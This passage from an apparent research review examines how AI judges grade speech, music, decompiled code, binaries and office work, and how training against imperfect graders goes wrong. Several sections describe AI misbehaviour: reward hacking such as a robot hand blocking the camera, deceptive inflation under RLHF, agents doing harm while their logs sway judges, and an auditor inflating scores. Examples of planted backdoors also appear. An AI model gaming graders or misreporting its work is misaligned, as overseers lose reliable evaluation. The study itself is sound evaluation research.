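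A judge may not need the sound to rank speech systems well, because systems that follow instructions better often produce better words too. *Hearing Between the Lines* (2026) reports that a language model given only transcripts matched or beat an audio judge on SpeakBench, the benchmark on which Manakul and colleagues obtained their 0.91, and on a second benchmark of spoken replies. SpeakBench was meant to test expressive speech, so either much of the answer could be worked out from the words or the audio judge made little use of the sound.

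Two benchmarks from September 2026 also report good agreement with people. In *MultiTalk* (2026), which tests long conversations among several speakers, Gemma 4 31B's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.85–0.89 on three groups of qualities, compared with 0.73–0.77 for Qwen3.5 27B. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 82.6% of decisions about individual criteria, slightly more often than the people agreed with each other (79.3%).

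But the people in *MSI-Bench* could see the judge's written evidence, so if the judge misheard something, its account could mislead them too. Similarly, the engineers in *Text2CAD-Bench* could not see faults that were missing from the shared renders. These figures also don't distinguish judgments based on the voice from judgments based on the words. Repeating the counterfactual audits with newer judges would test more directly whether they use the audio.

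### Music as a written score

Music is harder for many graders than speech. OpenAI's *GDPval* grader struggled with sounds other than voices, and Sun and colleagues grade one synthesizer task partly from a screenshot. A written score is a more informative substitute for the audio than a screenshot, because a language model or ordinary code can read the notes.

*Libretto* (Xu, 2026) describes a text format that gives the pitch, starting point and length of every note, separated by part and bar. Software uses this text to measure 29 features of a piece, including its rhythm, harmony and repetition, and compares them with those of 314 existing songs. An AI agent can then revise a piece that is, for example, unusually repetitive. The features describe the structure of the music and don't measure its quality.

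The format keeps almost every note except drums, which it omits. In Xu's test on 18 files, it lost only 11 of 57,885 non-drum notes, but drums made up 21% of all notes on average. The format also flattens differences in loudness, rounds away the small timing variations that make a performance sound human, and does not preserve the original instruments. A judge could use such a musical score to check a melody or a chord progression, but not whether a recording sounds distorted or a singer is out of tune.

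Language models can misread music even when they receive it as text. In *Can LLMs understand LilyPond?*, Spanio, Torabi and colleagues (2026) gave four language models scores in LilyPond, a text format for sheet music. The models picked the right genre from four options 79–96% of the time, but counted the bars correctly in at most 3% of the scores. They also almost never located errors inserted on purpose (F1 of 0.041 or lower). These were fairly small models that had to answer without reasoning first, so stronger ones would probably do better. A program can count bars exactly, so a developer doesn't need a language model for that.

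## How do judges grade programs they do not run?

People want a program for what it does when it runs. A language model can read a program's source code from start to finish, but a judge that only reads the code has to infer what the program does. Often the judge has no source code to read, because the artifact is a compiled file.

### From source code to binary

Source code is the text programmers write in a language such as Python or C. An interpreter can run Python directly from this text. For a C program, a compiler first translates the text into instructions for a particular kind of processor and saves them in a file called a binary or executable.

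A binary stores a program's instructions as numbers. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the five bytes b9 01 00 00 00, which make the processor put the number 1 in a register, a small slot for storing a value. Instructions vary in length and nothing separates them, so a reader has to know the processor's encoding even to see where one ends.

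A disassembler does this decoding and prints one line per instruction. A decompiler tries to reconstruct code that resembles the original C, but it has to guess much of it. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) explains that compiling discards variable types, function boundaries, and structures such as loops. Developers often strip the names from the finished file too, so Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, produces code full of labels such as FUN_00130550 and bVar49. According to *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026), AI agents that inspect binaries mostly read the output of Ghidra or its commercial rival, IDA Pro.

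A judge of software may receive any of these:

| What the judge sees | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The program's logic | Whether it compiles, whether the delivered binary came from it, and what it does on inputs the judge does not trace |
| Decompiled code | The approximate logic of the binary | The original names and types, and whether the decompiler guessed correctly |
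| A test log | Results on the inputs someone tried | Every other input |
| The generator's own claim | What the generator reports having done | Whether any of it is true |

### A judge that approved impossible code

Source code gives a judge the most information. The judge in Fetanat's study had the source code but still approved about 60% of one generator's invalid Python answers. The rest of the study shows how such approvals affect a benchmark score.

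The generators are two versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, with extra reinforcement learning. One version earned rewards for passing tests and the other for an AI judge's approval. In the original evaluation, 0.42% of each version's answers were invalid. When Fetanat generated new answers to the same 421 coding problems from the released model files, 63% of one version's answers and 67% of the other's were invalid. Nobody caused this on purpose. A corrupted file or a changed setting could explain the jump, but the records are too incomplete to tell. Since both versions broke, the study gives no reason to blame training on a judge's approval.

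Coding benchmarks often report Pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. The table shows the results for 128 attempts. The third column of scores counts an answer only if the judge approved it and Python could parse it.

| Generator | Invalid answers | Judge | Judge and syntax check | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 44.2% |
| Extra training on tests | 63.0% | 95.3% | 66.3% | 30.2% |
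| Extra training on a judge's approval | 66.9% | 96.4% | 66.5% | 28.3% |

With many attempts per problem, the judge's scores make the three generators look almost equally good. The judge put the original model 16 points ahead of the version trained on a judge's approval when each had one attempt per problem, but only 0.7 points ahead when each had 128. Extra attempts hide the damage from that training because a problem counts as solved if the judge approves any attempt, even by mistake. If a judge passed 60% of bad answers independently, five bad answers would have a 99% chance of getting at least one approval. Real verdicts on the same problem tend to be similar, so the score rises more slowly than this calculation suggests.

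The test scores are too low, though. For 257 of the problems, the prompt leaves out the function name that the tests use, so a correct program with a different name fails. When Fetanat supplied the names and generated new answers, the original model's score on those problems rose from 12% to 79%. That would bring its overall score to about 85%, so for this model, the missing names caused most of the gap between the judge's score and the test score.

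The syntax check gives firmer evidence against the judge, because code that Python cannot parse cannot be right. For the version trained on a judge's approval, the published percentages imply that the judge counted 126 of the 421 problems (30%) as solved when all the code it had approved for them failed the check.

Fetanat also deliberately broke code by adding an extra bracket to nearly all of 13,472 answers from the original model. The few he left alone were already invalid, so none of the 13,472 could run. The judge still approved 60% of the altered answers, down from 84% before the change. The Pass@32 score calculated from its verdicts fell only from 96.2% to 91.9%, although the correct score was zero.

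The judge had to reply with a single character and no reasoning. A judge that could reason first might catch more stray brackets. A larger judge did not do better in this case. A judge with 7 billion parameters approved 30% of the invalid answers from the version trained on a judge's approval, half the rate of the 72-billion-parameter judge from the same family. An ordinary parser, which checks code against the rules of the language, catches all the invalid answers with very little computation.

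### Tidy code that does the wrong thing

A parser cannot detect code that runs but does the wrong thing. Decompilers are useful for studying this problem because the original binary shows exactly how the reconstructed code should behave.

*CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that takes five numbers and returns the position of the first one that is not above zero. A decompiler called Angr produced a tidy version but declared the numbers as unsigned, a type that cannot be negative. The computer then reads −1 as 4,294,967,295, so the function treats it as positive. Another decompiler, Ghidra, produced a version that gave the right answers but was hard to follow, with a calculation inside a condition, so a judge that went by appearance would prefer Angr's incorrect version.

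Their benchmark therefore measures three properties separately. For readability, three language models compare the decompiled code with the original source and score it from 1 to 10 on 18 criteria. For recompilability, a language model gets up to 50 rounds to fix whatever stops the code from compiling into a binary. For functionality, software runs the original and rebuilt binaries on the same inputs and compares what they print.

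With one of the repair models, 1,945 of 3,200 attempts produced a binary. Only 1.2% of those binaries printed exactly what the original did, and another 15.7% matched in part. The 1.2% figure understates the decompilers' accuracy, because each binary contains between 12 and 48 test functions and one faulty function prevents an exact match. In the binaries where the researchers could observe individual functions, 78.5% of the recorded inputs and outputs agreed. If 12 functions each had a 78.5% chance of working, all 12 would work only about 5% of the time.

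IDA Pro and Ghidra led on both readability and functionality, so readability was a fair guide to which decompiler to use. However, it poorly predicted the functionality of individual results, since binaries compiled with the most aggressive speed optimization produced the least readable code but scored highest on functionality.

Even the ranking of decompilers becomes unreliable when language models write the code. In *DecompileBench*, Gao, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested 23,400 functions from 130 open-source programs. They put each decompiled function back into its original program, ran the program on stored inputs, and checked whether it took the same branches the same number of times. Separately, a language-model judge compared pairs of outputs on 12 aspects of quality, with the source code as a reference.

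The judge strongly preferred MLM, a language model built for decompiling, to Hex-Rays, the decompiler in IDA Pro. Their Elo ratings were 1581 and 1162, a gap that on the usual scale means winning about 92% of comparisons. But only 20.0% of MLM's functions behaved like the originals, compared with 41.8% for Hex-Rays. The difference arose mostly because MLM's code compiled less often. Among functions that compiled, 63% behaved like the originals for MLM and 72% for Hex-Rays.

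When GPT-4o-mini rewrote Hex-Rays's output, its code compiled as often as Hex-Rays's own (58%), but only 25.4% of its functions behaved like the original functions. In one case, it changed a call to xmlSAX2ErrMemory into a call to handle_xml_memory_error. The new name is easier to understand, but no function with that name exists. The compiler gave only a warning, and the program failed when it ran.

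Two experts rated 30 samples and largely agreed with the judge (a kappa of 0.778, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This is limited support for the judge's verdicts on readability and little evidence of how the code behaves. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may preserve behavior better.

### Passing every test and still behaving differently

Developers often accept decompiled code if it compiles and passes the tests supplied with a benchmark. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, measured how many errors this misses. They used fuzzing, a technique that runs a program on large numbers of automatically varied inputs:

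1. Software writes a driver, a small program that feeds inputs to the original function.
2. A fuzzer called AFL++ varies the inputs to explore as much of the function as it can, and saves a collection of them.
3. The researchers compile the decompiled function and run it on the same inputs.
4. They compare the value each version returns, the data it writes and the global variables it changes, and record any crash or endless loop.

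The original function supplies the expected answers, so nobody has to write them down. For functions from real projects, a difference counts only if it recurs in four repeat runs.

Of the 12,133 decompiled functions that passed every supplied test, 4.9% behaved differently from the original on the new inputs. In 77% of those cases the output changed without a crash, so a user would have had no warning.

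One of these functions, decode6, converts a number into a position on a grid. It divides the grid into bands six columns wide, though the last band can be narrower. The language-model decompiler SK2Decompile used one variable for both the fixed width of six and the width of the current band. Its version passed all ten supplied tests because none reached the last band. For the inputs 100, 16 and 8, it returned (8, −2) instead of (12, 6).

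The researchers also tested 291 functions from real projects on GitHub. Ghidra's code compiled for 75% of them and matched the original on every input for 74%. When LLM4Decompile, a language model, refined Ghidra's output, the share that compiled rose to 90% but the share that matched fell to 62%. The refinement fixed 42 of Ghidra's failures but broke 77 functions that Ghidra had decompiled correctly. A developer who looked only at the compile rate would choose the less faithful version.

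The main reason seems to be how each tool handles missing information. Ghidra leaves placeholders such as "undefined4" for details it cannot recover, and these often stop the code from compiling. A language model tends to replace them with plausible inventions. Among compiled functions from GitHub, 53% of those with an invented field, type or function call behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without. Harder functions may lead to both more inventions and more errors of other kinds, so the inventions may not explain the whole difference. But when the model replaces the placeholders, a judge can no longer use them to see where the code is uncertain.

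This can hide security flaws. In a further test of 287 functions with known vulnerabilities, LLM4Decompile's output compiled for 183, and 25 of those no longer crashed on the input that triggers the flaw. A judge reading those 25 could correctly find no flaw in the code and still be wrong about the binary. Ghidra's own output had no such cases.

### Searching binaries for backdoors

A judge deciding whether a binary is safe usually has no source code and no trusted original to compare it with. To test AI agents in this position, Grabowski and colleagues hid backdoors (secret ways to take control of a machine) in open-source network programs. The agents received the compiled files, along with Ghidra and a similar tool, Radare2. In most tasks, they had to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor.

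In Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49% of the tasks. Models raised false alarms on clean binaries 28% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved 49%, with a 17% false-alarm rate, and a version of GPT-5.2 Codex solved 46% with no false alarms. The benchmark has only 33 tasks in total, so the zero false-alarm rate is based on a small number of clean files. The models date from early 2026 or before, and current ones may do better.

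Some of the failures had little to do with access. The researchers added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that assigns addresses to devices on a network. Those lines ran any command sent in a certain part of a network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact function and the call that runs the command, then dismissed it as a normal feature without checking where the command came from.

Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, found a similar pattern on 88 puzzles in which an agent must recover a secret string from a binary. On hard puzzles, the nine models they tested usually recovered the program's structure but failed to work out what the program did. Few of these attempts succeeded with more time or reasoning effort.

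The choice of decompiler can also change the verdict. Efe and Raina (2026), in *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*, compiled 50 harmless and 50 malicious programs and asked language models to classify them from decompiled code alone. GPT-5.4-mini had an F1 score of 71.8% with output from the decompiler Ghidra, 61.1% with output from RetDec, and 79.5% with both. Most errors were missed malware. Four of the five main models did better with both versions, but when given both, they were also instructed to report malware if either version gave convincing evidence. That instruction alone could have raised the share of malware they caught.

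Microsoft has tested a more complete system, Project Ire, which can call decompilers and other analysis tools. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports that, in a test on Windows drivers, the system caught 83% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that on a harder test it caught only 26% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones, though 89% of the files it flagged were malicious.

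That last figure depends heavily on the share of files that are malicious. Together, the three percentages imply that more than half of the files in the harder test were. If only 1% had been, only 6% of the files the same system flagged would have been malicious.

### What running a program leaves open

Running a program reveals faults that a reader may miss, but only on the inputs someone tries. In *Recompilation Is Not Enough*, Huang, Liu and Chi (2026) used a language model to repair decompiled versions of 104 standard command-line programs. Their first working version of "cut", which extracts columns from text, passed a few quick checks but only two of five official tests. After two more rounds of repair, it passed all five.

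After any repairs, 91 of the 104 programs passed their tests, 4 compiled but still failed, and 9 never compiled. A pass is weaker evidence of correctness for programs that were repaired after failing a test, because the repair model received summaries of the failures and could fix those faults while leaving others. New tests would be a fairer check of these programs.

Even randomly chosen tests can miss a fault. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, 100 random tests will all pass about 37% of the time. Tests that resemble each other are worse at finding faults. SK2Decompile's version of decode6 passed all ten supplied tests but failed on 30 of the 100 generated inputs. Ten random picks from those 100 inputs would have exposed the fault about 97% of the time. Testing every possible input is impossible because decode6 takes three 64-bit numbers, which allow about 6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations.

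Fuzzing finds more varied inputs but still tests only a sample of the possible ones. Liu, Raff and Micinski generated inputs that reached an average of 82% of the branches in the functions from GitHub, so they treat their match rates as upper limits. The result also depends on what the tester compares. Gao and colleagues compared branches, so a function that took the right branches but calculated a wrong number could pass.

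A mathematical proof could cover every input, but it needs an exact statement of what the program should do. Symbolic execution reasons about many inputs at once by treating them as unknowns and following each path the program could take. Gao and colleagues point out that real programs have too many paths for this to work well.

Deliberate faults are especially hard to find by testing. In another of Grabowski's tasks, a web server ran any command that arrived in a hidden field called X-Forwarded-Debug. Ordinary tests would never send that field, so the server would pass them all. Claude Opus 4.5 found the backdoor within five minutes without running the server. It listed the functions each of the server's libraries imported, found one that runs system commands, and traced it to the code that used it.

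## Does giving the judge tools close the gap?

Claude Opus 4.5 could find the backdoor in the web server because it had software for taking the compiled files apart. Developers can also give judges tools to open a workbook, run a program or measure a solid before giving a verdict, so the judges are no longer limited to what a surface proxy shows. Results so far vary widely. One tool-augmented judge nearly matches human experts, while the Remote Labor Index judge, which could also open files, passed more than twice as many projects as human graders did.

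### How a judge with tools works

A judge without tools computes its verdict directly from the work x and the context C. You and colleagues describe a judge with tools as a loop. The judge starts with x and C, which make up its initial knowledge s₀. At each step t, it chooses a check aₜ based on what it knows so far, receives an observation oₜ, and updates its knowledge by some rule u:

sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ).

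A check might open a file, run a test or look up a fact. When the judge stops checking, it bases the verdict on everything it has gathered.

The judge in *GDP.xlsx* is a worked example. The benchmark asks questions about spreadsheets, and the judge grades the agent's written answer, not any file the agent makes. In one task, a user wants the codes in a clinical data dictionary for patients who have not left home in over four weeks or who have arthritis. The judge works in the same container as the agent did:

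1. It reads the request and all seven criteria. One criterion requires all eight codes for housebound patients, and another forbids any wrong code.
2. It reads the answer. It may open the data dictionary and run code to check a claim, but it may not complete the task itself or give credit for anything the answer leaves out.
3. It writes down its reasoning for each criterion before it decides. If a criterion fails, it must point to the part of the answer concerned.
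4. It marks each criterion as met or not met. The answer passes only if it meets all seven.

GPT-6 Astra's answer listed three of the eight codes, all correct. It met the criterion for avoiding wrong codes but failed the one for completeness and two others, so the whole answer failed. The judge's written reasons make such a verdict easy to check, but *GDP.xlsx* reports no comparison between its judge and human graders.

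You et al. also counted the tools in 34 judges. Running code and searching (the web or a local collection) were by far the most common. Few judges could operate software through its graphical interface. Search can supply facts but cannot measure a flange in a CAD model, and code can measure one only if a library can read the file. The survey compared five judges of this general type on three shared benchmarks and found uneven gains. But those benchmarks mostly test whether a judge picks the answers people prefer, which it can often do without opening a file.

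### Screenshots against saved files

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with ordinary code on tasks in desktop software. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 applications. For each application, a verifier program reads the result directly, for example from a saved file or the application's database. The AI judge reads the agent's log, picks the steps that seem most relevant and looks at the screenshots from those steps. It has a tool, but the tool only fetches more screenshots.

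People graded the agents' work on 120 of the tasks. The verifier agreed with them on 113 and the judge on 95. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to put "alpha" and "beta" in two neighboring cells but typed both words into one. The sheet looks almost right on screen, but code that reads the workbook finds the mistake. According to Wei and colleagues, the gap was larger in applications that rely heavily on a terminal, a window for typed commands. A screenshot shows only part of the terminal's output, so the judge has to infer the rest, while the verifier can check the resulting files.

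The two methods were closer on individual criteria, where the verifier agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. The difference is larger on whole tasks because each task has about seven checks, and one wrong check can change the verdict. The human annotators graded records of completed runs, and the paper does not say whether they also opened the saved files. If not, they may have missed some of the same hidden faults as the judge.

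The verifier was much less accurate before the researchers repaired it, agreeing with people only 85.2% of the time even though it had passed its own software tests. To find its bugs, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the verifier's verdicts with those of an AI evaluator. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the verifier was wrong on 76 of them. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of these errors. The repairs account for more than half of the verifier's final lead over the judge, so much of the code's accuracy came from checking it against an AI model. This method cannot find mistakes that the verifier and the evaluator share.

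### A judge that inspects the machine

A judge can also read the saved state. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, tested this on agents that may have done harm, such as stealing a file or changing a saved payment card. They kept the judge's model and its definition of harm the same and varied only the evidence. One version read the log of the agent's actions and messages. Another could not see the log but could inspect the machine the agent had used, without changing anything. A third had both.

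The table shows the share of real harms that each version caught. In the last column, a harm counts as caught if either of the first two versions reported it.

| Test | Log only | Machine only | One judge with both | Either of two separate judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system (44 harms) | 68% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| Browser (22 harms) | 23% | 95% | 91% | 95% |
| OS-Harm (61 harms) | 67% | 64% | 69% | 77% |

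Giving the judge access to the machine helped a great deal in the browser, where the log records a click but shows little of what it changed. It did not help on OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks that other researchers had collected. In some of those cases, the agent went along with a harmful instruction but left the machine unchanged, so the only evidence was in the log. A judge that inspects the machine afterward can also miss deletions. In one file-system test, the judge could not tell a deleted document from one that had never existed, because it had no copy of the machine's earlier state.

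The judge that inspected the machine also raised more false alarms. It flagged 14 of the 86 OS-Harm cases labeled harmless, while the judge that read the log flagged 6. Some of the 14 may have been harmful, because the people who labeled the cases worked from the log and could have missed harm that was visible only on the machine.

An agent's own account can also sway a judge that relies on the log. In a small experiment, Setia and colleagues varied only the wording of the task, keeping the agent's command and its effect the same. The log-only judge caught the harm in 4 of 6 runs when the task asked the agent to confirm that it had complied, and in 1 of 6 when the task also described the action as authorized. The machine-only judge caught the harm in all 6 runs with each wording. With so few runs, the log-only judge's drop from 4 to 1 could be chance.

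### A judge that nearly matches experts

The best evidence for judges with tools comes from Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their MKA benchmark has agents produce reports, slide decks, spreadsheets and other office files. The judge, which runs on GPT-6 Luna, gets the finished files in a fresh container. It can run code on them and turn pages into images, but it has no web access and does not see the files the agent started from.

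Three experts independently graded one deliverable for each of 50 tasks, and the judge graded each deliverable three times. The experts agreed with each other on 99.8% of criteria and the judge agreed with them on 96.2%, so nearly all of the judge's disagreements with the experts are its own mistakes. The study covered only the more important criteria, so the judge may do better or worse on minor points of formatting.

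These figures are far higher than the 65.7% and 70.8% reported for *GDPval*, mainly because the question is narrower. In *GDPval*, graders choose the better of two pieces of work, which is partly a matter of taste. An MKA criterion states the expected value or property, and often how far the answer may differ from it, so the judge only has to find the relevant figure and compare it. An expert has already done the harder part, spending three to eight hours on each task gathering the files, solving it and writing the rubric.

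A client deciding whether to accept a project has no such list and must notice what is wrong, judge how much it matters and weigh it against everything else. The Remote Labor Index judge had to make this kind of overall decision.

The list helps the judge catch unacceptable work. The MKA judge passes 7.1% of the criteria that experts fail, so if its mistakes are independent, it would miss two faults in the same deliverable about 0.5% of the time. The Remote Labor Index judge, which had no list of faults to look for, passed at least 11% of the unacceptable work from the newer models, even though much of that work probably had several faults.

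The file types differ too. MKA's tasks require documents, spreadsheets, slides, images and web pages, which free software can open. None require CAD models, recordings or animations, so its 96.2% is weak evidence of how well a judge would inspect those files.

High agreement on single criteria also does not make a judge reliable about a whole project. The MKA judge wrongly fails 2.1% of the criteria that experts pass. Each deliverable is graded on about 71 criteria, so if the mistakes are independent, a perfect one would pass them all only 22% of the time. Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the weighted share of criteria that each deliverable meets, so a single mistake changes the score only slightly. *GDP.xlsx* does require an answer to meet every criterion, and each task has about 11. By the same calculation, a judge with the MKA judge's error rate would fail about a fifth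 of perfect answers.

### From having a tool to changing the grade

A tool improves a grade only if the judge has the right one, chooses to use it, operates it correctly and then acts on what it finds. The studies include failures at each of these steps.

The tool a judge needs depends on the fault it has to find. Singh and colleagues tested this on an agent by removing its image viewer but letting it run code, including software that reads text in pictures. In one task, the agent had to find potholes in road-inspection photographs that the written log had left out. It tried image-processing scripts and printed the photographs as patterns of text characters, but it missed the potholes in every run. Its score fell from 96% to 65%. A judge that could only run code would probably struggle with the same photographs. On *GDPval*, removing the image viewer made no difference, because the agent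 could get the information it needed from text and spreadsheets.

Many judges decide when to use a tool. According to You and colleagues, some follow a fixed rule, such as always running code for a certain type of answer, while others call a tool only when their evidence looks weak. The second approach saves money, but the judge has to recognize that its evidence is weak. In Shah and colleagues' study of internet documents, judges with an incomplete record usually did not flag the gap.

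A plausible account of the work can make a judge check less. On OS-Harm, the judge that could inspect the machine made an average of 24.1 tool calls per case without the log and 12.6 with it. Evidence-gathering calls fell more sharply, from 18.5 to 7.4. Setia and colleagues conclude that a judge stops looking once it has an account of what happened. In one payment-card test, the judge found the harm when it inspected the machine without the log, but reported none when it also had the log.

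However, their results do not show that less checking made the judge worse overall. With the log, it caught slightly more of the harms on OS-Harm and in the file system, and one fewer in the browser. The judge may not have needed some of the tool calls it skipped, because a log can help it decide where to look. The stronger reason to use two separate judges is that they catch different harms. On OS-Harm, the pair caught 47 of the 61, compared with 42 for the single judge with both kinds of evidence. The pair raised 15 false alarms in 86 harmless cases, one more than the single judge.

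Tools can be hard to use correctly even on ordinary office files. The instructions for the MKA judge describe several problems. A common Python library returns nothing for a spreadsheet formula if no program has yet calculated and saved its result, so a judge might wrongly report that a total is missing. Another library skips the text inside tables in Word documents. A Word file can also be a page longer in one program than in another, so the judge must accept a document that exceeds a page limit by exactly one page.

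The MKA judge still failed some interactive web pages because it read their code without running them. A button may work even when the code doesn't make that clear. Only 8 of the 200 tasks ask for such pages, so the effect on MKA's scores is probably small, but it would be much larger on a benchmark of games or apps.

### Serious findings, generous scores

A judge can find a serious fault, describe it accurately and still give a good grade. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) observed this in an AI auditor for research, described in *The Last Human-Written Paper*. They propose that scientists publish a structured package with their claims, code, results and failed attempts, instead of only a written paper. The auditor reads the package without running any code. It lists the faults it finds, labels each by severity, and scores the package from 1 to 5 on six aspects of quality.

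The researchers planted five faults in each of 23 packages. One was a claim in favor of a method that the package's own records listed as a dead end. The auditor identified this fault in all 23 packages and called it critical in 22. The rubric prescribes a score of 1 or 2 for the relevant aspect in such a case, but the auditor gave all 22 a 3 or a 4. In 17 of the 23, it also rounded the average score up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold.

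The auditor had the evidence and understood it, so better access would not have helped. Liu and colleagues recommend that the AI model only list the faults and that ordinary code calculate the grade from the list. A critical contradiction would then automatically cap the score at 2. The model could still mislabel a critical fault as minor, but a person could spot that more easily than a generous average.

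The false passes in MKA look similar on a smaller scale, and most came from leniency. For example, the judge gave credit when the correct value appeared somewhere in the work, even though the agent had committed to a different one. It also accepted content that lacked a required label. In both cases, the judge had read the relevant passage.

### Checking with code or with a judge

The research packages also allow a comparison between a judge and a simple script. Before the auditor sees a package, a script checks that every required field is present and that every cross-reference points to something that exists. The researchers planted their faults after this check. As they describe the script, it would catch three of the five types: a claim that cites a nonexistent experiment, an experiment that cites a nonexistent claim, and a claim without the required statement of what would disprove it.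 The auditor caught 49 of the 69 faults of these types. It did worst on experiments that cite a nonexistent claim, finding 5 of 23, apparently because it works through the package claim by claim.

Catching the other two types requires understanding the text. These were contradictions with the package's own records and narrow results stated as universal ones. The auditor caught all 46, which the script could not have done.

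A programmatic verifier costs little to run once it exists, but someone has to decide in advance what it should check. Setia and colleagues describe a verifier that checked one place for a stolen file and missed the theft when the agent saved the file under another name. In four tests, the instructions described a harmful goal without naming a target. The benchmark's fixed checks caught one of the four harms, while both judges that could inspect the machine caught all four.

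Verifiers can also reject good work, especially after a software update. In one *OpenComputer* task, an agent correctly tagged three photographs in the photo editor darktable. The verifier checked a database where darktable no longer stores tags, so it marked four criteria as failed even though the agent had met them. A person or an AI model has to notice such a mistake, because the verifier will repeat it on every run.

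Some requirements are hard to write as code. Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks out of their benchmark because code could not reliably check every criterion. In a diagram, for example, code can confirm that an arrow exists, but it may not be able to determine whether the arrow visibly connects the right two boxes. CADSmith's judge needed pictures to detect shapes that were badly wrong but had plausible measurements.

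A judge that investigates each case is slower and more expensive. On OS-Harm, the judge that inspected the machine took about a minute and a half and cost 51 cents per case with GPT-4.1. With a DeepSeek model, it took two and a half minutes and cost under 4 cents. Those prices are low compared with an hour of an expert's time, but they add up when a developer grades millions of attempts during training.

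Setia and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge once over a set of tasks and studying the cases where it disagrees with the fixed checks. Developers can then turn each new kind of harm it finds into a rule that takes little compute. To detect the stolen file, for instance, a rule could search for the file's contents wherever the agent saves data. Checking the arrow in the diagram would still require a judge that looks at the picture.

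## What happens when a system is optimised against a judge that cannot see?

In reinforcement learning, the grader's verdict is the reward, and training makes whatever earns that reward more common. False passes therefore distort any published score and also train the generator to produce the kind of work that causes them.

Suppose a judge sees only renders of the brackets a generator produces. At first, 5% of the brackets are solid, 5% are hollow but look identical in the renders, and 90% are visibly broken. The judge passes the solid and hollow brackets, so it reports a pass rate of 10% when the true rate is 5%. If training makes passing brackets more common and keeps solid and hollow ones in the same proportion, the visibly broken ones disappear. The judge now passes every bracket, although half are hollow. Its false-pass rate, the share of bad brackets it passes, has risen from about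 5% to 100% even though the judge has not changed. If it had passed hollow brackets even slightly more often than solid ones, further training would eventually have left only hollow ones.

### A hand in front of the camera

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind encountered this problem while training simulated robots on human feedback. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to hold its hand in the camera's line of sight, which looked like a grasp on video.

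In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed a person pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was better. They fitted a small neural network, called a reward predictor, to the person's choices and trained the robot to maximize the predicted reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a robot to do backflips. But the person can judge only what the clips show. From one camera angle, a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it, so a robot can be rewarded for a grasp it hasn't made.

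The standard versions of the robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used include a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. They removed the penalty because a person watching video clips cannot see torque.

More feedback helps when the fault is visible. In the video game Pong, a predictor fitted only to clips from early in training sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies went on forever. A person who keeps watching can notice this and mark it down. With the robot hand, more comparisons from the same camera could have added more approval of the faulty behaviour. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the same evaluators judge depth.

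### How good behavior looks

Training on human comparisons is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF produces when the evaluator sees only part of what happened.

Let h be everything that happens in one run of a task, and G(h) its true value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log. The observation model P(o | h) gives the probability of each observation for each run. In the main results every run produces one fixed observation, O(h). The evaluator then forms a belief B(h′ | o), the probability that run h′ took place given what they saw. The run appears to be worth

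G_obs(h) = Σ B(h′ | O(h)) · G(h′),

which is the average value of all the runs that the evaluator considers possible, weighted by how likely each seems.

A policy π is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Its true objective J(π) is the average of G(h) over the runs it produces. J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs(h) over the same runs, so it measures how good the agent's behavior looks. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator sees everything. Lang and colleagues show that, with fixed observations and unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF favors the policies with the highest J_obs, not the highest J.

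The evaluator can be wrong in two directions. Let E⁺(π) be the average overestimate, counting a run as zero if the evaluator does not overestimate it, and let E⁻(π) be the average underestimate, counted in the same way. Two kinds of bad behavior then have exact definitions, each relative to a reference policy π_ref:

- Deceptive inflation: E⁺(π) > E⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The policy looks better than the reference and leads the evaluator to overestimate it more.
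- Overjustification: E⁻(π) < E⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The evaluator underestimates the policy less, but its true value is lower.

The robot hand fits the first definition, which doesn't require intent. Lang and colleagues illustrate the second with a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem compares a truly optimal policy, π_true, with a policy that maximizes J_obs, π_obs. If neither is optimal by the other's standard, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π_true. The proof is short. By definition,

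J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

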